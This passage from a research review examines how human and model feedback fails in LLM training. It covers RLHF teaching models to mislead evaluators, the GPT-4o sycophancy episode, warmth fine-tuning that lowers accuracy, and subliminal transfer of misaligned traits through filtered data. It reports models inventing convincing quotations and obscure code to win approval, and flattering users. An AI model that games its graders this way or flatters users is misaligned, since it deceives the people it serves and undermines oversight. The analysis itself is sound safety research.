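Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or extended reasoning. Their later examples suggest that o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B had the same weaknesses. But they picked these examples by hand, and took the ones about avoidance from the hardest 1% of questions, so the examples show that such failures happened but not how common they were.

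There is better evidence on prompt stability. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on sets of ten subtly different versions of an instruction. GPT-5, the most reliable, scored 18.3% lower on this measure than on the original instructions. If a model must succeed on all ten versions, an independent failure rate of about 2% per prompt is enough to produce this drop. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0, compared with 57.1 for Llama 3.1 70B, so stability can improve a great deal without a larger model.

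*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning. Larger models were more accurate and more consistent when the researchers paraphrased a question. Reasoning further improved accuracy and consistency, but the reasoning models still changed their answers often.

Avoidance now varies widely between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe species, and the prompt allowed "NA" as an answer for an unknown species. The small gpt-5-nano gave false information in 0.5% of cases, GPT-5 in about 2.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in 92%. Instruction training therefore doesn't have to remove avoidance, at least when the prompt offers it as an option. But because every species was invented, a model that answered "NA" to everything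 would have had a perfect score.

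## When people are the judges: persuasive errors and flattery

Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell whether people accepted wrong answers because training had made the answers more convincing or because the questions were hard to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers to the same questions from before and after RLHF. People mistook wrong answers for correct ones much more often when the answers came from after RLHF.

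### Three minutes to check a long story

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one and argue for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's unit tests (34 on average), each of which runs the program on an input and compares its output with the expected one.

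Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, on example answers and then trained them with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models. One was trained on data from an earlier project in which people judged answers and arguments without a time limit, and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for coding. In a pilot, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

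For the final evaluation, 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an answer. Three minutes is very short, since most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens.

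| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's verdicts on answers and arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest unit tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

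The share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions can't explain the increases of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. After training with the first reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Carelessness doesn't explain the increases either, because evaluators used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

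One reading question was about the effects of open-access journals. Both models chose the wrong answer. The earlier model defended it with vague remarks about publishers' costs, while the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed with the trained model because its "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier program failed the first one. The trained model's code was also more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators found it harder to spot mistakes by reading it.

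### Approval can rise without accuracy

A grader's approval rate depends on accuracy and on how well the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones:

$$A = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that are right, $a$ is the share of right answers that the grader approves, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the grader approves. With $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, approval is 60%. If the policy makes its wrong answers more convincing and raises $f$ to 0.65, approval rises to 72.5%. With $f$ still at 0.4, the policy would need to raise its accuracy from 50% to 81% to get the same gain. Inventing a quotation may be much easier for a small model than understanding a long story.

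Each extra right answer raises the expected reward by $a - f$. If answers are easy to check, $a$ is close to 1 and $f$ is close to 0, so improving accuracy raises the reward substantially. If the grader can't check them, $a$ equals $f$ and improving accuracy doesn't raise the reward. Exploiting this weakness is a form of the over-optimisation seen with InstructGPT's reward models, but it is harder to detect because developers who read the answers may share the weakness.

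Human data is not solely to blame. Two of the three reward signals came from human judgments, but the third, for programming, used no preference labels, and evaluators still accepted more wrong programs. That reward imitated how people check code, but any developer who used a few easy tests to save time could create the same incentive.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for correct choices in the reading task and for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after training on the weaker rewards. This suggests that the problem comes from a reward that doesn't reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones, whether a person or a program supplies it.

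### The reward model never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reading experiment made it almost impossible to reward accuracy. The training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, with none of the passage.

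Under these conditions, $a$ and $f$ are nearly equal. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With the reward model trained on Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the passages.

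The repair doesn't settle whether RLHF made the model's remaining errors more persuasive, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They also did not retrain with the other two rewards. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. Its code cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs.

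Wen told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the passage was intentional, because the human judges in the earlier project had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other aids. If so, the judges' verdicts may have been sound, but the reward model had no access to the evidence behind them and could learn only which arguments sounded right.

The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but they still show how bad people can be at catching the errors of a model that has learned to sound right. Chandna and colleagues accept that this danger exists in principle, and note that it has already appeared in products trained on feedback from their own users.

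### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how ChatGPT used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes measurements or a comparison with a version trained without the new reward, so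 it is unclear how much of the problem came from that reward.

User ratings could have contributed to the flattery. A paid annotator usually judges an answer to somebody else's question, but a ChatGPT user may be rating a reply about their own business plan or their quarrel with a relative. Agreement is pleasant in the moment, and the user may not discover for months that the advice was bad. A thumbs-down can still be useful, since it often means something went wrong.

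Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that could delay a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it, but this test relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have shown up in this test as an improvement.

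Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it saw that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, and it spent about a day restoring the previous version.

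OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try certain updates early. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually see the results of the advice they get, but a person can remain satisfied with a false belief for years.

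### Warm answers that a model wrote

Flattery can also enter through demonstrations. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to sound kinder, then tested whether they still gave correct answers. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and all had already been instruction-tuned.

People wrote the questions in the training data, and models wrote all the answers. The researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from conversations that users had shared online and had GPT-4o rewrite each in the voice of a close and supportive friend. They instructed it to keep every fact unchanged and checked 50 of the rewrites by hand. The training used only SFT, with no preference pairs, reward model or user clicks.

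The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average than those of the original models. The rise was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grading against human annotations.

The gap grew when the user seemed to need support. When the message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points therefore fits these harder conditions better than plain questions.

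Fine-tuning on any rewritten answers might have made the models less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of them on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. GPT-4o had made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes introduced in the warm replies would probably have carried over. Errors in the training answers are therefore unlikely to have caused the warm models' decline.

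The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop for the smallest model. A developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without fine-tuning, also produced more errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The experiment shows that a model can become less truthful without human preference labels in the final stage of training, but it doesn't rule out an earlier human influence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have already learned to associate warmth with agreement, either from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from earlier preference training. Fine-tuning on warm answers might then have strengthened that association.

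### How stable are human labels?

Some of people's judgments are unreliable even before a policy learns to exploit them. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had scored the same or similar material more than once in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt.

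One PRISM participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The form required a score even though it is hard to have a settled opinion about a routine greeting. In PluriHarms, ratings varied with the wording of the prompt. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

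The overall frequency is less clear, because the main text reports differences of at least 15 points in 20% of 683 similar pairs from PRISM, while an appendix reports them in 55% of about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators, a realistic number for preference data. Filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. If the more consistent annotators are right, the others' mistakes lean towards leniency and won't cancel out, contrary to the idea that human labels are noisy but unbiased.

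However, the filter measured how much a person's scores varied among different prompts on one theme, compared with random selections of that person's scores, not whether people gave the same prompt the same score twice. Someone who gives every question about drugs an 80 therefore looks more consistent than someone who gives a general question 20 and a request for a recipe 90, although the second person may be judging more carefully. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators can change many labels, but not that the filtered labels are better. The researchers didn't train reward models on both versions to find out.

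### Experts with incompatible standards

Hiring experts may not solve this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used eight five-point scales to rate each of 360 model-written answers to invented messages, written as if from people with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists first had a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales.

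The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Raters disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on answers about ADHD.

These low figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. If most answers are of similar quality, the correlation will be low even when raters' scores are close, because there is little real difference to agree on. The psychiatrists' scores were typically about half a point from their average. But some differences were large and systematic, especially on whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear enough.

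One psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 on this scale because the answers didn't explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was usually satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging these scores to 3 would train a reward model to treat such answers as mediocre, though neither psychiatrist thought they were.

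More labels from the same people would not resolve this, nor would paying them to be more careful. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and keeping their ratings separate where they disagree. The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common each view is.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

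Some labels that developers buy as human data may not come from people. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), researchers increasingly recognise undisclosed chatbot use as a problem in studies that pay people for written responses. They can reduce it, but not eliminate it, by disabling copying and pasting, showing the task as an image or forbidding chatbots.

While recruiting programming evaluators, Wen and colleagues blocked copying in the interface and dropped candidates who submitted ChatGPT-style evaluations during a trial phase. A click on "A" or "B" would be harder to recognise as a chatbot's work than a written explanation, so chatbot use could easily go unnoticed in preference data.

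Suppose that people pick the better of two answers 75% of the time, while a chatbot biased toward long answers picks it only 40% of the time when it is the shorter one. If a third of the annotators secretly use that chatbot to choose, the better answer wins about 63% of the comparisons in which it is shorter. Randomly flipping a quarter of purely human labels would give almost the same rate, 62.5%. The developer might conclude that the annotators were tired and buy more labels, which would not remove the chatbot's bias.

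### Does a model judge do better?

A model judge doesn't get tired, has no personal stake in a user's business plan, and can read a 5,000-token passage in much less than three minutes. The repaired reading experiment suggests this can be useful. Its reward model had learned from ordinary human votes, but once it had the passage, training against it made the policy more accurate.

Some human weaknesses have close parallels in models, though. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's labels, much as rewording altered the harm ratings in PluriHarms. It also reports that models often rely on superficial cues when they label hate speech or sarcasm. The position bias of Google's judge was a similar fault. A developer can at least test a model for such faults thousands of times at little cost, whereas testing people that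 often would be expensive.

Persuasive errors can also mislead models, as they did the Gemini judge in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment. That judge could read each solution in full, so access to the text isn't enough if the judge can't follow the reasoning. Replacing people with models doesn't prevent sycophancy either. It rose in Olmo 3 after training on preference pairs that came almost entirely from models.

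Unstable human labels also make model judges harder to check. Developers often choose a judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, as Google did for its summaries. If different wording or a different panel would change the human labels, high agreement may only mean that the judge has reproduced quirks specific to one dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues add that consistent ratings aren't necessarily valid, because a rater can apply the wrong standard every time.

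This limits what a model judge could do about the psychiatrists' disagreement. It could apply one rule to every answer, either requiring an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI or accepting a suggestion to seek professional help. If the judge is prompted only to check whether the answer sets appropriate boundaries, it will still apply a standard that nobody chose. Writing the rule into the prompt leaves the choice with the developer and lets clinicians see what they are being asked to accept.

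## What model-generated data can carry over unnoticed

Anyone who read the warm answers that GPT-4o wrote for Ibrahim and colleagues could have guessed that training on them might change a model's manner. But reading the data doesn't always reveal what a model might learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated text, even after a filter has removed every mention of that preference. They called this subliminal learning.

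### An owl-loving model writes numbers

The experiment uses two copies of one model. The researchers give the first copy, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that refers to the trait, then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the rest, without the owl prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students trained on these lists named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Code and written mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits. Teachers that Cloud and colleagues had fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

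Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, because few developers train chat assistants on lists of numbers. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as microscopes. One copy of the model, called a teacher, had a prompt about loving a particular animal, and a neutral teacher did not. A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words linked to the animal. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 nano, called students, on 10,000 paraphrases from each teacher. The neutral teacher's student was the control, with the same source sentences, filters and amount of training.

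| Animal | Rise over control, unrelated sentences | Rise over control, sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

For the last column, the teacher paraphrased insults, including one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The student still came to like dolphins more. The researchers found that the paraphrase had softened the insult in at most 0.3% of the accepted samples they checked. They relied mostly on judge models, so they could have missed subtler differences in meaning.

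### Why unrelated outputs pull a student towards its teacher

Suppose the teacher and student both start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and learning the trait moves the teacher to $\theta_T$. The student then learns to copy the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Close to the starting point, the gap between their outputs is about $J(\theta_T - \theta_0)$, where $J$ records how much the output changes when each parameter changes. One step of training on the squared gap moves the student by

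$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\,(\theta_T - \theta_0)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying the two models' movements parameter by parameter and adding up the results gives

$$(\theta_T - \theta_0)\cdot \Delta\theta_S = \eta\,\big\|J(\theta_T-\theta_0)\big\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the trait on balance. If the teacher learned the trait in a single small step, that step was in the direction that improves the trait fastest, so a small student step also improves it if its dot product with the teacher's step is positive.

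Suppose a teacher and a student each have two parameters, both starting at 0. Learning the trait moves the teacher to (2, 1). The unrelated output is the first parameter minus the second, so the teacher's output is 1. The student can match it by moving to (0.5, −0.5). Its second parameter moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two moves is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5, so the student still moves toward the trait overall. A student that started at (0, −3) would have an output of 3 and could match the teacher by changing its parameters by (−1, 1), to (−1, −2). The dot product is then 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so copying the same output moves this student away from the trait.

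Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the argument to show how copying an unrelated output changes the student's answers on the teacher's own task. Their guarantee also assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point and, in its strict form, that the student takes a single training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested many steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. After the teacher learned the digits, the student learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

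The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on about 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still copied the meaningless outputs as well as before. This result is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the remedy is impractical because a developer would have to know the hidden trait to remove it. A milder remedy, which kept the student close to its starting point early in training, left accuracy at 49%.

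Something similar seems to happen inside language models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt about loving an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Cancelling the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers removed nearly all the effect. This may also explain why students built on a different model from the teacher's pick up so little, since each model represents the same animal differently.

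### How much depends on a shared start?

The first experiments found no transfer between different base models, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes this as the rule. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Using small Pythia and OLMo models, they trained student models on number lists generated by teacher models with a preference for a particular animal. In the table, "Start" means the random parameters a network has before pretraining.

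| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different start and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

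A shared start therefore isn't strictly necessary, but the effect is usually small without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at ordinary language. On-policy distillation depended less on a shared start, and it transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals with that prompt and in 13% with an empty one. Tang and colleagues did get transfer by training a whole 160-million-parameter network, so "artifact" is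 too strong. The dependence on the prompt makes testing harder, because a trait could stay hidden until testers use the same prompt as the training data.

### What a filter can miss

Harmful traits can carry over as well as harmless ones like a taste for dolphins. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give misaligned answers and used it as a teacher. The teacher answered benign prompts, a judge model removed any answer that looked misaligned, and a fresh copy of Llama, the student, trained on the rest. The original model gave misaligned answers in 6.7% of tests, the teacher in 83.3% and the student in 57.6%.

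When mathematics problems replaced the general prompts, the student's rate was only 25.6%, despite more than six times as many examples. Askin and colleagues conclude that the data control how much of the trait transfers. Alternatively, the general answers may have contained faint traces of bad advice that the judge missed, which are less likely in mathematics answers. But faulty text can't fully explain the transfer, because in a further test the student matched the teacher's token probabilities on the dataset's own correct solutions, and its rate still rose to 21.8%.

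Filtering by meaning is therefore not enough when the teacher itself is suspect, a concern *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. Statistical checks might work better. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number appeared, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia but 5–36% in OLMo. A developer could look for unusual number frequencies, though they would not reveal which trait was involved. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the training updates from such data correlate with the direction used to bias the teacher, which could help an auditor who already suspects a particular trait.

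Preference labels can carry a trait too, at least under favourable conditions. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy scored each list by how much more probable it became when the copy was told in its prompt that it loved lions. The list that gained most became the chosen answer, and the list that gained least became the rejected one. On 96% of questions, a student trained on these labels with DPO favoured lions more than a student trained on the reversed labels. The figure was 82% for cats and 52% for pandas.

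When the researchers had the prompted judge choose between two lists, as developers normally would, the figures fell to 12%, 0% and 34%. An ordinary judge's labels may therefore transmit hidden preferences poorly. Selection still deserves attention, because a model can influence a dataset it didn't write. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing preference data by how closely a biased model agrees with it.

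These experiments don't show that ordinary synthetic datasets contain hidden traits. In most of them, one teacher with a deliberately strong trait wrote every example, and the student was a copy of the same model. Alpaca's student and teacher came from different companies, and most large datasets mix several models' answers with human text. The experiments are more relevant to a developer who turns one model into several specialists and then distils them into a single model. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly. That should help, but Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees.

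### Safety pairs from several models

Besides picking up hidden traits from its teacher, a student can learn the wrong lesson from the way a developer pairs good answers with bad ones. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained them with DPO on answer pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the pairs. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4o gave its worst safety grade.

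| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Harmful answers, average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's best, by reward model | Student's worst, by reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from 11 models, by reward model | Worst from 11 models, by reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset, by human label | Original dataset, by human label | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from 6 models, by reward model | Worst from 6 models, by reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
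| GPT-4o's | Student's | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | Student's | 55% | 33–69% |
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset | Student's | 57% | 31–69% |

The last three methods did worst, although their chosen answers came from strong models or had won a human comparison. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the student wrote every rejected one, any consistent difference in phrasing is enough to identify the chosen answer. The student can then lower the DPO loss by writing more like GPT-4o, without learning which requests are dangerous.

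DPO makes this worse because it gives little weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. If style alone produces a margin of 5, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007, and the model learns almost nothing more about safety from that pair. When both answers come from the student, they share its style, so any difference between them is more likely to be in content.

The training runs fit this explanation. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, the loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers nearly perfectly. With the student's own pairs, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores overlapped. More overlap wasn't always better, since pairs that are too alike may contain little information about safety. The researchers couldn't identify the shortcut. Training on one set of pairs led to 51% harmful answers.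 Matching the average lengths gave 49%, cleaning up the formatting gave 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt gave 53%.

The comparison also changes two things at once. In the three worst methods, nobody checked whether the chosen answer was safer than the student's. Comparing the student's own pairs with the 11-model pairs is fairer, because a reward model chose both, and the gap there is only 14% against 22%. On a cruder test, which looks for standard refusal phrases, the student's own pairs never do better than the 11-model pairs. Some answers without those phrases may have been harmless, but this result still makes the advantage of self-generated pairs less certain than the finding that the three unchecked methods do poorly.

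A developer could easily miss the problem, because when Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from general UltraFeedback prompts, average scores on five standard tests barely differed by source. A model could learn a similar shortcut from Ai2's pairs for Olmo 3, which always label the stronger model's answer as the better one, although neither answer comes from the model in training.

### When models train on their own output

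Subliminal learning can occur in a single round of training and can leave a model's abilities intact. Model collapse, by contrast, is a gradual loss of variety that occurs when each model trains on the previous model's output.

Suppose 1% of human-written answers about a drug mention a rare side effect. A model learns the frequencies exactly and writes 100 answers, and the next model trains only on those. There is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of them mentions the side effect, in which case no later model in the chain can recover it. Otherwise its share drifts at random from one generation to the next, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) models as a random walk. Eventually, the side effect appears in either no answers (99% probability) or all of them (1%). *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this end state total collapse, in which the model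 puts all its probability on one token.

Larger samples slow the drift, but a bias towards common answers speeds up the loss of rare ones. If each generation halves the rare answer's share, that share falls from 1% to 0.03% in five generations. If half of each training set is fresh human data, the share settles at about 0.67% instead.

Keeping the old data also helps, because the original mention stays in the training set and each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total, so its random errors matter less. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), test error kept growing when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but quickly levelled off when it was added to that data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the final model can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

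An outside check, such as a program that tests answers to math problems, adds information the model lacked. It stops errors from building up but doesn't protect rare cases by itself. If a model solves 60% of common problems and 20% of a rare kind that makes up 1% of the set, keeping only correct answers cuts the rare kind's share to 0.34%. The developer has to collect extra attempts at the rare problems to restore the balance. Lambert writes that in practice collapse mostly affects models trained on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and that human data, varied teachers, removal of duplicates and strong filters largely prevent it.

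### What a human-labelled sample would catch

People could expose subliminal learning by labelling a sample of the finished model's answers, if the questions touched on the trait and came with the right system prompt. Labelling the training data would not expose it, because there is nothing wrong with a list of numbers or a faithful paraphrase. If the trait shows in 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though the labeller still has to recognise it. Replacing human labellers with a related judge model would be risky, since preference leakage could make it favour the same habits.

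Human labels on the safety training pairs would reveal chosen answers that were no safer than the rejected ones, but a simple classifier is a better test for a shortcut based on style, which human labels would miss if every label was correct. The consequences would be obvious in the finished model, because labelling its answers to 100 harmful requests is enough to tell a rate of 14% from one of 54%.

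Collapse is harder to see because every answer in the sample may be good. Detecting a fall in a rare answer's share from 1% to 0.5% takes more than 4,000 answers from each model. Having people write questions about rare cases and checking whether the model can still answer them is much less work.
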